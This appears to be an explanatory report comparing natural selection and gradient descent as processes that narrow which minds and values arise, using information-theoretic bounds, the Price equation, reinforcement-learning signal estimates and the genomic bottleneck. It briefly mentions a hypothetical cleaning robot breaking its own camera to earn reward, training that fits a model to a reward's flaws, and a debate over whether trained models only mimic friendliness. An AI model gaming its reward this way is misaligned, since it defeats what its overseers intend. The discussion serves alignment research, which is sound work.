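# How natural selection and gradient descent constrain which minds arise

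## What it means for a process to constrain minds

Natural selection and gradient descent both produce complex, goal-directed behaviour without anyone designing it piece by piece. Natural selection built the brains of animals, including humans, over hundreds of millions of years. Engineers use gradient descent to train artificial neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In both processes, many small changes accumulate because of their effect on some measure of success, which is offspring for natural selection and a score for gradient descent.

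Natural selection and gradient descent each rule out some minds and make others likely through their raw material, their measure of success and the way they make changes. A process constrains minds to the extent that it narrows the range of minds that could result, compared with a stated baseline. This narrowing matters most for values, because people would like to infer from a mind's origin what it will want. That inference is safer when the process allows fewer outcomes.

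### The two processes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* (2024) gives the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for selection: individuals of a species differ, offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. Darwin used wolves as an example. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey, starve less often and leave more young, which inherit the long legs. Over enough generations, long legs spread from a few wolves through the population. An organism's fitness is its expected contribution of offspring to later generations. New variants come from mutation, which is random change in the DNA. In a finite population, a variant can also spread or vanish by chance, which geneticists call drift.

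Gradient descent works on a neural network, which is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers called weights. The weights determine what output the network gives for each input. Training needs a measure of how wrong the outputs are, the loss. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, likens the procedure to finding the bottom of a valley in the dark with a ball: put the ball down, let it roll a little, stop it, let it roll again. Position on the hillside stands for the weights and height for the loss. In symbols, each step is

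θ ← θ − η∇L

where θ is the full set of weights, L the loss, ∇L the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and how steeply) and η the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Take a network with a single weight and a loss of (θ − 3)². At θ = 5 the slope is 4, so with η = 0.1 the weight moves to 4.6 and the loss drops from 4 to 2.56. The next step brings the weight to 4.28. A real network makes the same move for billions of weights at once, usually estimating the slope from a small random sample of the training data. Hanada points out that the ball finds only a local low point, which may or may not be the lowest on the map.

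A language model is trained in stages. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that its weights start out random. Pretraining on large bodies of text then teaches the model to predict the next word, and post-training fits it for uses such as following instructions. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, describes how each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced. The later stages often include reinforcement learning, which makes responses more or less likely according to a reward score.

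The two processes also act at different levels. CuriousApe11 (2023) observed in the LessWrong post *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* that selection shapes a brain's architecture and learning rules. Gradient descent, by contrast, sets the weights inside an architecture that people have already chosen.

### Spread, nearness and fidelity

Values are systematic preferences that guide a mind's choices, whether or not it can state them. The phrase comes from *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026). Heylighen thinks that people are unaware of most of the values they act on. Someone who always picks the quiet table has a value in this sense, and so does a model that reliably refuses to help with forgery. The definition doesn't require feelings or a drive to survive. Heylighen denies that language models have either, but he credits them with "acquired preferences", which count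 as values under this definition.

Spread is how much the outcomes differ when a process is repeated under similar conditions. Suppose a laboratory trains the same model ten times, changing only the random starting weights. The spread on a value such as preferring an unwelcome truth to a comforting falsehood is narrow if all ten models hold it and wide if only six do.

Nearness is how close the resulting values are to human ones, whatever their spread. Ten models that all preferred the comforting falsehood would have just as narrow a spread as ten that all preferred the truth. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares note that lions routinely kill other lions' cubs so that they can have more of their own, as do many other animals, including some primates.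 The number of species that do this suggests that selection repeatedly produces the behavior under certain family arrangements, even though it is far from human morality.

A process can therefore produce a narrow range of minds whose values are all far from human ones. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss an old science fiction idea, aliens with the family structure of ants. Workers so closely related to their queen would not need the general sense of fellowship that helped early humans. If every planet with such creatures produced the same loyal, pitiless workers, their values would be perfectly predictable but still far from ours. The philosopher Boudry (2025) claims more generally, in *The Selfish Machine*, that natural selection is brutally competitive and tends to produce selfish, aggressive creatures. If so, tight constraint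 by selection would be a reason for worry. But the same process also produced people who look after strangers, so the tendency allows exceptions. Human values also vary, since individuals and cultures disagree about a great deal, so being near human values has to mean being close to that range, not to any one point in it.

Fidelity is how closely the resulting values match what the process rewarded. Evolution rewarded leaving offspring, but humans want pleasure, love and the satisfaction of curiosity. These wants are proxies that were correlated with leaving offspring in the environment where humans evolved, but often no longer are. Hanada's examples are contraception and the taste for sweet food, which once led people to scarce nutrition and now makes them overweight.

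High fidelity does not guarantee good values. Hanada describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that is rewarded whenever it detects no rubbish, and that might learn to break its own camera. A robot that wanted only to detect no rubbish would be perfectly faithful to its reward but useless to its owner. Humans seem lucky that their values are not faithful to natural selection, since few people would swap love and curiosity for wanting only to have as many descendants as possible.

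Judgments of fidelity also depend on how one describes what the process rewarded. *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* argues that people mostly still pursue the things selection shaped them to pursue. On this view, people who choose not to have children are still following their evolved motivations, which always included things besides children. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* (LessWrong, 2026) makes a similar point about dogs, which breeders selected for good behaviour in the settings where people actually put them, not for reproductive success in every conceivable environment. A contented childless couple is a failure of fidelity if selection rewarded having descendants in any environment, but a success if it rewarded the mixture of wants that used to lead to descendants. Neither description is plainly wrong,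 so a claim about fidelity needs to specify which one it uses.

### Constraint in bits

Population genetics has a way of putting a number on constraint. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, compare how likely each outcome is with selection and how likely it would be without:

D = Σ ψ log₂(ψ/φ)

The sum runs over all possible outcomes. For each outcome, ψ is its probability with selection and φ is its probability without selection. The sum, D, is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If selection makes no difference, every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0, and D is 0. In the simplest cases, each bit of D corresponds to halving the number of options.

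A stretch of DNA with *l* letters has 4ˡ possible sequences, because each letter can be one of four. If all of them are equally likely without selection, and selection then fixes *n* of the letters and leaves the others to chance, only one sequence in 4ⁿ survives. Each survivor is 4ⁿ times as likely as before, so D = log₂ 4ⁿ = 2*n* bits. Ten fixed letters make 20 bits, however long the stretch is. If a second population evolved under identical conditions, the *n* letters would be the same and the rest would probably differ, so fixing more letters raises D and reduces the spread between populations.

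The same arithmetic applies to values. Suppose there are 1,024 value systems, all equally likely initially, and a process that always produces one particular system. That system's probability rises from 1/1,024 to 1, so D = log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. A process that leaves 1,000 systems out of 1,024,000 also gives D = 10 bits, because D depends on the share that survives. D is also the same whether the surviving system is the kindest or the cruellest, so nearness and fidelity need separate evidence.

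Most real processes constrain outcomes only partially. If a process raises the chance of one of two outcomes from 50 to 90 per cent, D is about 0.53 bits. Small amounts like this can add up. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 organisms with 1,000 genetic sites, each with two variants, one of them slightly better for the organism. Selection contributed only about 0.088 bits at each site, roughly equivalent to raising a chance from 50 to 67 per cent, but the total for the trait that all the sites jointly affected was 88 bits. A process can tightly constrain a trait without fixing any of the parts behind it, so weak constraint on individual genes (or individual weights) is poor evidence that the mind they build is weakly constrained.

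D is an imperfect measure of narrowing because it also counts shifts. Suppose that without selection outcome A occurs 999 times in 1,000 and outcome B once, and that with selection each occurs half the time. D is then about 4 bits, although the outcomes have become more varied. Concluding that the range is narrow therefore requires checking the spread of the outcomes as well as D.

### What the figure leaves open

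Every such figure depends on the baseline φ. For genes, the baseline has a clear meaning: the same population with mutation and drift but no selection, which produces roughly random DNA. But Hledík and colleagues assume the same relation between genes and traits with and without selection, so any limits in that relation, such as which kinds of brain DNA can grow at all, apply in both cases and add nothing to D. Counting those limits would require a wider baseline, such as all physically possible brains, and nobody knows how to assign probabilities to those.

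Trained models can be measured against several baselines, with very different results. Suppose some value system has a chance of 1 in 1,024 under a broad baseline of networks, but 1 in 2 among models that have finished pretraining. A last stage of training that makes it certain supplies 10 bits relative to the first baseline and 1 bit relative to the second. Developers already use the second kind of baseline in practice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a separate model that has learned from people's comparisons of responses. Hanada explains that developers add a penalty for moving away from the model as it stood before that stage, with the distance measured by the same Kullback–Leibler divergence. The effect of late training will look small on this scale, partly because the penalty limits it, and the figure leaves out whatever pretraining had already settled.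 Bits of selection and bits of training can be meaningfully compared only if both are measured from the same φ.

The other difficulty is that most of the bits may have nothing to do with values. A rule for divergences, the chain rule, lets one split the total:

D(competence, values) = D(competence) + D(values | competence)

The last term is the extra constraint on values among minds that are equally capable. If a process supplies 1,000 bits and 990 of them go into making a creature that can see, move and plan, 10 remain to specify what it wants beyond what its abilities already imply. The human genome has about 3 billion pairs of letters and so could hold at most 6 billion bits, but those letters also have to specify livers and immune systems. Hledík and colleagues prove that the information in a trait can never exceed the information in the genes, and one reason for the gap between the two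 is that selection may favour genes for their effects on other traits. A genome's total information is therefore only an upper limit on how much selection has constrained values, and the true amount may be far lower. The same problem applies to a language model's weights, which hold French grammar and the capitals of Europe along with any preferences. Competence may still narrow values indirectly, if some abilities are hard to acquire without certain wants, but that has to be shown case by case.

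### The dispute over human values

Yudkowsky and Soares think that the small size of the genome helped make humans kind, and that gradient descent will not have the same effect. They argue that our ancestors gained by looking like good friends, and that genes that built real friends were a "simple hack" for producing that appearance, whereas gradient descent can store a vast number of separate conversational patterns and so has many other ways to produce the same behaviour. They think universal kindness is more likely to arise in an alien society than to arise spontaneously in an AI trained to solve artificial problems and predict human text. The economist Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases the core of their case as the claim that knowing a mind came from selection or training tells you little about what it will want outside the conditions that formed it.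 Their opponents put more weight on where the training data comes from and who sets the rewards. Heylighen holds that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, because both are in the text, and *Against Coercion* (2026) likewise argues that moral regularities in human-generated data can pass into a model. The essay on selective breeding adds that developers choose the data and the rewards, and that gradient descent adjusts every weight directly, so developers can tie human concepts to a model's motives in a way no breeder could. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system can learn to predict what friends say without becoming friendly, just as it can learn to predict what drunk people say without getting drunk. The breeding essay concedes this for a model that merely understands what its developers intend, but holds that good post-training can connect that understanding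 to the model's motives, at least to a large extent.

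## How each process changes a mind, and how much it can write

Both sides of that dispute rely on claims about how the two processes work. Judging those claims requires knowing what one step of each process can change and how much information many steps can store in a genome or a set of weights.

### One step of selection

In 1970 the geneticist George Price published an equation for how the average of any trait changes between generations. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses it to compare evolution with machine learning. The equation is

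Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

where z is an individual's value for the trait, z̄ the population's average and w relative fitness, meaning an individual's reproductive success divided by the average. The first term, the covariance, is large when individuals with more of the trait also leave more offspring. The second covers any tendency of offspring to differ from their parents, for instance through mutation. Suppose half of a population scores 0 for boldness and half scores 1, and that the timid half has a relative fitness of 0.9 and the bold half 1.1. The first term then raises the average from 0.5 to 0.55. If every offspring also falls 0.01 short of its parent, the second term brings the average down to 0.54.

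Frank stresses that this is only a way of splitting up change, true of any population because it assumes nothing about causes. It becomes more useful once one splits the covariance as well, into the variance of the trait and the slope of fitness against it. In the example the variance is 0.25 and the slope 0.2, which multiply to 0.05. A trait therefore moves fast only if fitness depends on it and individuals differ in it. Russell Lande, another geneticist, extended this in the 1970s to several traits at once:

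Δz = Gβ

Here β lists the selection gradients, which show how steeply relative fitness rises with each trait when the others stay fixed. G is a table of heritable variation. It contains the variance of each trait and, for each pair of traits, a covariance that shows how far parents pass them on together. For two traits the equation becomes

Δz₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂
Δz₂ = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

The gradient update from the previous section has the same form, with the learning rate η in place of G and with loss playing the part of fitness with its sign reversed. Take animals in which selection favours both boldness (β₁ = 0.3) and patience with the young (β₂ = 0.1). A gradient step applied directly to the two traits, with η = 0.5, would raise boldness by 0.15 and patience by 0.05. What selection does depends on G:

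| Heritable variation | G₁₁ | G₂₂ | G₁₂ | Change in boldness | Change in patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal and independent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| None in patience | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | +0.15 | 0 |
| Bolder animals are less patient | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.4 | +0.11 | −0.07 |

In the second row, patience does not change, however strongly selection favours it, because the animals have no heritable differences in patience. In the third row, selection for boldness lowers patience by 0.12, while direct selection on patience raises it by only 0.05. The animals still become fitter, but the gain (the sum of each change multiplied by its gradient) is 0.026 instead of 0.05. With a complete trade-off (G₁₂ = −0.5) and equal selection on both traits, neither trait would change.

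If patience had not affected fitness in the third row, it would have fallen by the full 0.12. A preference that doesn't affect fitness can still shift for generations because it shares genes with a trait that does, which is one source of poor fidelity.

Gradient descent has no G, but it can still lower a trait that training rewards, because it adjusts weights, and traits can share weights just as they share genes. Suppose a tiny network's boldness equals its first weight, and its patience equals 0.6 times its second weight minus 0.8 times its first. Training rewards the two traits at the same rates as before, 0.3 and 0.1. Raising the first weight by one unit gains 0.3 through boldness and loses 0.08 through patience, so the slope of the reward for that weight is 0.22. The slope for the second weight is 0.06. With η = 0.5, the weights rise by 0.11 and 0.03, so boldness rises by 0.11 and patience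 falls by 0.07, as in the third row.

The two processes differ in where such obstacles come from. Selection can use only the differences that exist among living individuals, and strong selection uses them up. Gradient descent accounts for the effect of changing each weight, even if no network has ever had that change, so a missing variant cannot block it. Engineers can also choose how to rescale the step. Frank notes that natural processes determine the table of variation in biology, while people choose its counterpart in machine learning. For example, Adam, a widely used training method, adjusts the step for each weight based on that weight's past gradients.

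### Random mutations that follow the gradient

Under some conditions, selection on random mutations follows the gradient without anyone calculating it. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved this for a procedure that adds a small random number to every weight of a network, keeps the change if the loss does not rise, and otherwise restores the old weights. As the mutations shrink, the average over many repetitions of this procedure approaches a form of gradient descent with steps of fixed length. A version that sometimes accepts mutations that raise the loss approaches ordinary gradient descent. In one simulation, a network with 90 weights learned to reproduce a sine wave, and the average of 1,000 runs of the mutation procedure closely followed the path of gradient descent. With a deeper network of 7,489 weights, an average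 over such runs gave almost the same network as gradient descent.

However, only the averages match. Individual runs scattered around the path, and in the version that accepted some harmful mutations, they looked little like it. Two processes can therefore have the same average outcome but very different spreads. Life on Earth is a single run, so it could differ greatly from the average.

Random mutation also wastes most of its movement. According to the formula that Whitelam and colleagues derive, a proposed mutation moves the network downhill by about 0.4σ on average, where σ is the typical change to one weight. The whole mutation has a length of about σ√n across n weights, which is about 217 times the downhill movement for 7,489 weights and about 80,000 times for a billion. Gradient descent puts its whole step into the downhill direction. Finding that direction takes only about twice as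 much arithmetic as running the network once, according to *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines of efficient ways to adapt language models.

The proof leaves out populations, sex and changes to the network's architecture. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, also objects that its rule for accepting mutations comes from statistical physics, so evolutionary biologists can learn little from it. Grimmer starts from an asexual population whose members reproduce in proportion to their fitness and mutate randomly. The average genotype then moves by the population's variance times the slope of fitness. When the variance is small, this slope becomes a gradient and the variance acts as the learning rate.

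Grimmer then shows that one can follow a small part of the population instead of the whole, provided one adds the right amount of random drift. That amount depends on the mutation rate and on how the variance of that part changes. With this drift added, ordinary gradient descent on random samples of data simulates evolution faithfully. Adam does so only if its momentum term, which carries over part of earlier steps, is changed.

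This link is stronger than the one Frank offers. Frank's general law describes any update as a force multiplied by a table like G, plus bias and noise. Grimmer objects that the law lets us sort the parts of an algorithm into these categories but not identify an evolutionary mechanism that would produce them. Frank presents the law as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. But Grimmer's result covers only asexual reproduction, in which offspring inherit the whole genome more or less intact. Sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes in every generation, so the equivalence does not carry over directly to the animals whose minds this report discusses.

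A more basic objection is that gradient updates are directed, whereas mutations arise whether or not they help and are then tested in living creatures. Gradient descent has no pool of candidates and rejects nothing. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) nevertheless counts it as a kind of selection, because the weights vary, each state resembles the one before, and states near an optimum change more slowly and so last longer. Arthur concedes that the gradient biases the variation, but compares this to selective breeding, where people control the variation among offspring.

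Arthur's broader category does capture how selection and gradient descent both build complex things by keeping partial successes. Opening a lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters by trying whole combinations at random, at one guess per second, would take about 10²⁵ years. Keeping each correct letter as it turns up cuts this to about ten minutes.

The blindness of mutation still constrains which minds evolve, though, because which mutations arise, and in what order, helps decide where a lineage goes. Every intermediate form also has to survive and reproduce. Arthur illustrates this with the puzzle of turning HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time, with a real word at each step. A half-trained network doesn't have to survive or reproduce, but it does have to lie on a path that the gradient can follow, so gradient descent rules out different minds than natural selection does.

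### How much selection can store

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, argued that evolution stores information very slowly. If two parents have 16 children and only two of them breed, selection has picked one in eight, which is 3 bits. For mammals he put the limit at roughly 1 bit per generation, shared among all the genes in the population. Copying errors would also cap the total it could maintain. He assumed one error per 100 million DNA letters per generation and one death to remove each harmful mutation, in which case selection could protect about 100 million letters, or 25 megabytes.

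Yudkowsky's simulation failed to reproduce the 25-megabyte figure. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, rewrote the program and found that the amount of information selection could maintain scaled as the inverse square of the mutation rate. If true in general, this would allow the entire human genome to be meaningful. Yudkowsky added a note advising readers not to cite his calculation, though he still thought that a rate of about one bit per generation fitted the observed pace of evolution.

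The speed limit itself is older. Hledík and colleagues trace it to Motoo Kimura in 1961 and to Worden in 1995, who concluded that the information gained in a generation cannot exceed the cost of selection, a measure of how unequally individuals reproduce. Both worked with models that left out chance. Later work, including David MacKay's in 2003, found that populations can exceed this limit, notably when sex recombines their genes. Hledík and colleagues prove a more general bound:

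ΔD ≤ kN⟨C⟩

D is the divergence from a population without selection, N is the number of individuals, and ⟨C⟩ is the expected cost in that generation. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on the choice of both parents. The cost is

C = Σ x w log₂ w

where x is the share of each genotype in the population and w its relative fitness. If half the population leaves no offspring and the other half leaves twice the average, C = ½ × 2 × log₂ 2 = 1 bit. This is Yudkowsky's case of half the children dying. His limit was in effect C, and the new one is C multiplied by kN. The multiplication is there because selection influences every draw of a parent for the next generation, so a population of 10,000 makes thousands of slightly loaded draws, not one.

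The weaker selection is, the closer a population can come to the bound. Suppose a helpful variant appears in one of 100 asexual individuals. Without selection, it has a 1 per cent chance of taking over. If only its carrier can reproduce, it takes over in one generation. This gains log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, at a cost of selection of 6.6, which is one bit per unit of cost. Very weak selection gains up to N bits per unit of cost, or 100 in this case. Strong selection is inefficient because most of its cost comes from forcing the population along an unlikely path, while only the end of the path counts as stored information. The older limits were so strict because they came from models without chance, which described strong selection.

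Hledík and colleagues calculate a bound of 600 bits per generation for an effective population of 10,000, with selection on both parents and an average selection cost of 0.03. Over a million generations, that would be 600 million bits, a tenth of what the human genome could hold. They doubt that this much accumulated, since some selection was probably strong and changing conditions would have undone earlier gains. Even so, the bound is 600 times the maximum rate Yudkowsky proposed.

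Mutation also erodes what selection has stored, so maintaining information has its own cost. With very strong selection, a population can maintain about 0.69/μ bits per unit of cost, where μ is the mutation rate at each site. With weak selection on independent sites, the figure is

N / (μ(1 + 4Nμ))

For μ = 10⁻⁸ and N = 10,000, these come to about 69 million bits and a trillion bits. The second is far more than the 6 billion bits the genome could hold, so some other constraint probably sets the limit. When mutations are frequent relative to the population's size, the formula approaches 1/(4μ²), the same inverse square as in Wei Dai's simulation. Watkins showed in 2008 that without sexual recombination, a population cannot maintain more than roughly ln(N)/μ bits, or about 900 million with these numbers, however strong the selection.

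### Genomes and weights compared

Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human genome is constrained*, estimated that selection currently preserves 8.2 per cent of the human genome, with a range of 7.1 to 9.2 per cent. They looked for stretches where selection had kept out insertions and deletions, and compared the results across pairs of closely and more distantly related mammals. The preserved share is about 246 million of the genome's 3 billion letters, which at 2 bits each could hold 492 million bits, or roughly 60 megabytes.

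The true amount could be lower because, as Hledík and colleagues point out, these regions probably contain less than 2 bits per letter, since different sequences can often do the same job. It could also be higher, because regions with no detectable selection could hold a good deal of information in total, spread thinly over many sites. Rands and colleagues estimate that evolution has gained or lost half of today's functional sequence outside the protein-coding genes in the last 130 million years or so. The genome therefore holds much less information at any moment than selection has written into it over time.

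Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), cited by Thinking Machines, found that language models can store about 2 bits per weight. This figure is for models trained for a very long time on artificial datasets containing a known amount of information. By this measure, one weight holds as much as one letter of DNA. A model with 8 billion weights could store 2 gigabytes, more than 30 times as much as the functional genome, and a model with a trillion weights could store 250 gigabytes, about 4,000 times as much. The gap would be larger if we counted only the DNA that affects the brain.

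These figures support Yudkowsky and Soares's premise that gradient descent has far more room to store information than the genome does. They do not show that a trained model uses that room to store separate conversational patterns. They also compare a finished model with the instructions for building a brain, and the brain later learns a great deal that its genome does not contain.

### A signal at every token, or one per attempt

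Pretraining adds information to the weights quickly because every token, a word or piece of a word, supplies a correction. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord calculates how much information each token provides. A model that knew nothing would need about 16 bits to pick the next token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. Knowing how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits. Ord estimates that once training is well under way, the model can predict so much from context that the next token provides only about 3 bits. Thinking Machines puts the usual figure closer to 1 bit.

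Even at 1 bit per token, 10 trillion tokens of text would supply 10 trillion bits, five times what a trillion weights could store at 2 bits each. A model of that size cannot memorise its training text, so it has to find regularities or lose detail. Ord checks the 3-bit figure by noting that GPT-4 had about 3 bits of memory for each token it trained on, but he counts about 30 bits per weight. At the measured 2 bits per weight, GPT-4 had only 0.2 bits of memory per token. This correction is large, but still small compared with the gap between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

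In the most common form of reinforcement learning for language models, the model produces a whole answer, perhaps after thousands of tokens of reasoning, and then receives one score. Thinking Machines argue that each attempt can convey only a small, fixed number of bits, however large the model. Each update is a direction in the space of weights, determined by the model and its answer, multiplied by how far the score was above or below average. Information about what the reward favours can enter only through that multiplier. If the multiplier can take only B values, it carries at most log₂ B bits, which is 1 bit for a pass or a fail. Ord adds that a pass-or-fail task yields the full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 90 per cent, it yields about 0.47 bits.

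Reward supplies very little information in total. Thinking Machines trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, went through 5.3 million episodes, which gives less than a megabyte. To test the argument, Thinking Machines froze the 8 billion weights of a model and trained only a small add-on of 3 million adjustable numbers. The model learned mathematics problems as well as it did when every weight was trained, as expected if reward supplies so little to store.

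Ord estimates that reasoning models receive less than 1 bit of information for every 10,000 tokens they generate, and less than 1 bit per million tokens on the longest tasks. These are upper limits, but changes to training could raise them. Graded scores could convey more than a pass or fail, and Thinking Machines note that a model also trained to predict its surroundings could learn much more from each episode.

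Natural selection resembles this kind of training more than it resembles pretraining. An organism's life is a long episode with a single outcome, its number of offspring, and that outcome doesn't identify which of its many actions helped. The bounds are also similar in form, since the information available to selection grows with the number of parents drawn, and the information available to training grows with the number of episodes.

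Although reward carries so little information, reinforcement learning can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or thousand steps, and sometimes produces strong gains in ten. Millidge (2026), in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, suggests that this works because the information is relevant to the task. The reward is a single bit about exactly what trainers want, while most of what a model learns from predicting a token has nothing to do with whether it will solve a given problem, and so is noise for that purpose. Millidge's best evidence is that training a model to imitate its own successful answers works less well than reward, even though it supplies a signal at every token.

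On this account, reward can only teach a model things close to what it can already do. It cannot teach a language from scratch, because that takes far too many bits. For harder tasks, developers first train the model on text that resembles the behaviour they want, so that it succeeds often enough for reward to reinforce its successes. Thinking Machines make the same point about the extreme case, where a model that never succeeds gets the same score every time and learns nothing. Selection then has no variation to act on, as in the second row of the table.

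Millidge calls the explanation speculative and offers no measurements of the signal or the noise. The explanation also assumes that the reward exactly matches what the trainers want. When it doesn't, the same precision works against them, because training also fits the model to the reward's flaws.

### Does more information mean tighter values?

A large model can store thousands of times as much information as the functional genome, but this doesn't mean that training constrains values more tightly than selection does. More storage allows more differences between models. Each extra weight, at 2 bits, multiplies the number of distinguishable networks by four, and only the training data and rewards narrow them down again. Stored information makes minds more alike only if the process would produce the same information on another run, and much of what a model stores may be peculiar to its own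 run. If ten models each memorised a different company's archives, they would all store gigabytes of information that did nothing to make their values alike.

Coarse values, by contrast, need very little information. Picking one value system out of 1,024, as in the earlier example, takes only 10 bits. The functional genome has room for nearly 50 million times that, and the 320,000 bits of the mathematics run are 32,000 times as much. So selection and reward can each carry enough information to settle something like whether a mind prefers truth to comfort. A shortage of bits limits how much detail they can specify. A reward signal of 320,000 bits cannot settle a million unrelated yes-or-no questions about how to behave, but it can strengthen one general disposition over another, and that disposition may then settle all of them. Millidge adds that in large models a small change to the weights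 can produce a large change in behaviour.

More information therefore does not always specify values more tightly. Thinking Machines, Ord and Millidge all discuss performance on tasks, mostly mathematics and programming, so applying their arguments to values is an inference. If that inference holds, the effect of a few bits of well-targeted information depends heavily on which existing dispositions it can strengthen. Pretraining supplies the dispositions that reward strengthens, while those available to selection depend on the heritable differences in a population and on what a genome of this size can build.

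## What a small genome and a limited energy budget can build

The human genome holds far too little information to list the connections in a human brain. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than 1,000 connections each, which makes at least 10¹⁴ connections. Specifying which of the 10¹¹ neurons a connection goes to takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so the whole list would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is about 600,000 times what the entire genome can hold, and the list would still leave out the strength of each connection. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, similarly estimate that the genome holds about 10⁹ bits, while the wiring of the cortex alone (the brain's outer layer) takes at least 10¹⁵ bits.

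The genome of the worm *C. elegans* is large enough to specify individual connections between neurons. A table showing which of the worm's 302 neurons connect to which has 302² entries, or about 90,000 bits, and the genome can hold 200 million bits. Worms from an inbred strain also have largely the same wiring. A mammal's genome is too small to list every connection in the brain, so it has to contain rules for growing them.

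### Rules for growing a brain

A very short wiring rule, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours", can produce a grid of any size. Other rules depend on molecules on cell surfaces that guide growing nerve fibres to their targets. Genomes can also save space by reusing the same circuit. Zador notes that the visual and auditory areas of the cortex have quite similar wiring, which fits the old idea that the cortex consists of many copies of one basic circuit.

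Rules like these can still produce very specific behaviour. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ in length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Rats that have never met a fox still fear the smell of one. Monkeys raised without seeing any faces prefer faces the first time they see them, though they have to learn which face belongs to whom. So a small genome can build in particular attractions and fears if it doesn't have to specify too many separately.

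Developmental rules often involve chance. Shuvaev and colleagues give the example of a rule that each neuron should connect to about 10 per cent of its neighbours. With such rules, one genome can produce many different brains that share a general pattern. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) points out that even genetically identical twins can lead very different lives. The details that the bottleneck keeps out of the genome can therefore differ between individuals.

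Genomes could also have been larger. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, although even that would be about 15,000 times too small to list the connections in a human brain. Zador suggests that a limited genome may be an advantage because it prevents overfitting, or fitting the evidence so closely that predictions about new cases go wrong. In his example, a straight line through the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 predicts that 10 comes next, but a formula with five adjustable numbers can fit all four points perfectly and predict 42. A small genome would tend to store the equivalent of the straight line.

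### Growing a large network from a small one

Shuvaev and colleagues tested this idea with two artificial networks. The large one performs a task and represents the brain. The small one represents the genome. It takes the labels of any two neurons in the large network and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair produces all the weights of the large network.

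They describe the goal as minimising

J = E₀ + λH

where E₀ is the large network's error before it has any training of its own, H is the amount of information in the small network, and λ sets how much that information counts against it. In practice, they chose a size for the small network and then reduced the error as far as they could.

The researchers started with random weights in the large network and trained it briefly on the task. They then trained the small network to reproduce the resulting weights, and used its imperfect copy as the large network's starting point in the next round. They repeated this 500 times for the image tasks. The table shows how well the large network did on new images as soon as the small one had generated its weights, and how well an ordinary network did after full training.

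| Task | Large network | Small network | Compression | Correct at the start | Correct after full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 numbers | 1,973 numbers | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 numbers | 613 numbers | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | 1,369,738 numbers | 14,958 numbers | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

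A network with random weights gets about 10 per cent right on either task. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights for the digits, the score fell to 10 per cent, so the small network had stored which connections should be strong, not just the overall mix of strong and weak ones. On the photographs, compression gave the large network a head start but did not make it learn faster after that.

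Compression did not always pick out features useful for other tasks. A network generated for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started with random weights. But when the researchers retrained a network generated for photographs to read house numbers, it learned as quickly as one that had inherited all the original weights, although it had inherited 92 times fewer values. When they passed on only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50 per cent correct after 3.2 passes through the data and the uncompressed version after 4.8. Passing on only the last two layers, however, made learning slower than starting from scratch. The small network had stored both the early layers' features, which were common to many images, and the last layers' features, which were specific to the old task.

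These compressions are also mild compared with the 600,000-fold compression a human genome would need. On the video game *BeamRider*, the large network kept almost all of its skill up to about 3,500-fold compression. Shuvaev and colleagues expect their method to scale well because doubling the number of neurons adds only one binary digit to each neuron's label. This slow growth shows how small a genome could be, but not how well the brain it built would work.

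Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues applied the method to networks with memory in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026). Their networks took in a string of ones and zeros and had to report facts about earlier digits, such as whether the latest digit matched the one five steps before. Each time a network learned one level of difficulty, the researchers added a copy of the same module, a group of 20 to 80 neurons, to handle the next. A small network generated only the connections between modules. It needed hardly any more adjustable numbers as the tasks got harder, whereas direct training needed a new set for every module.

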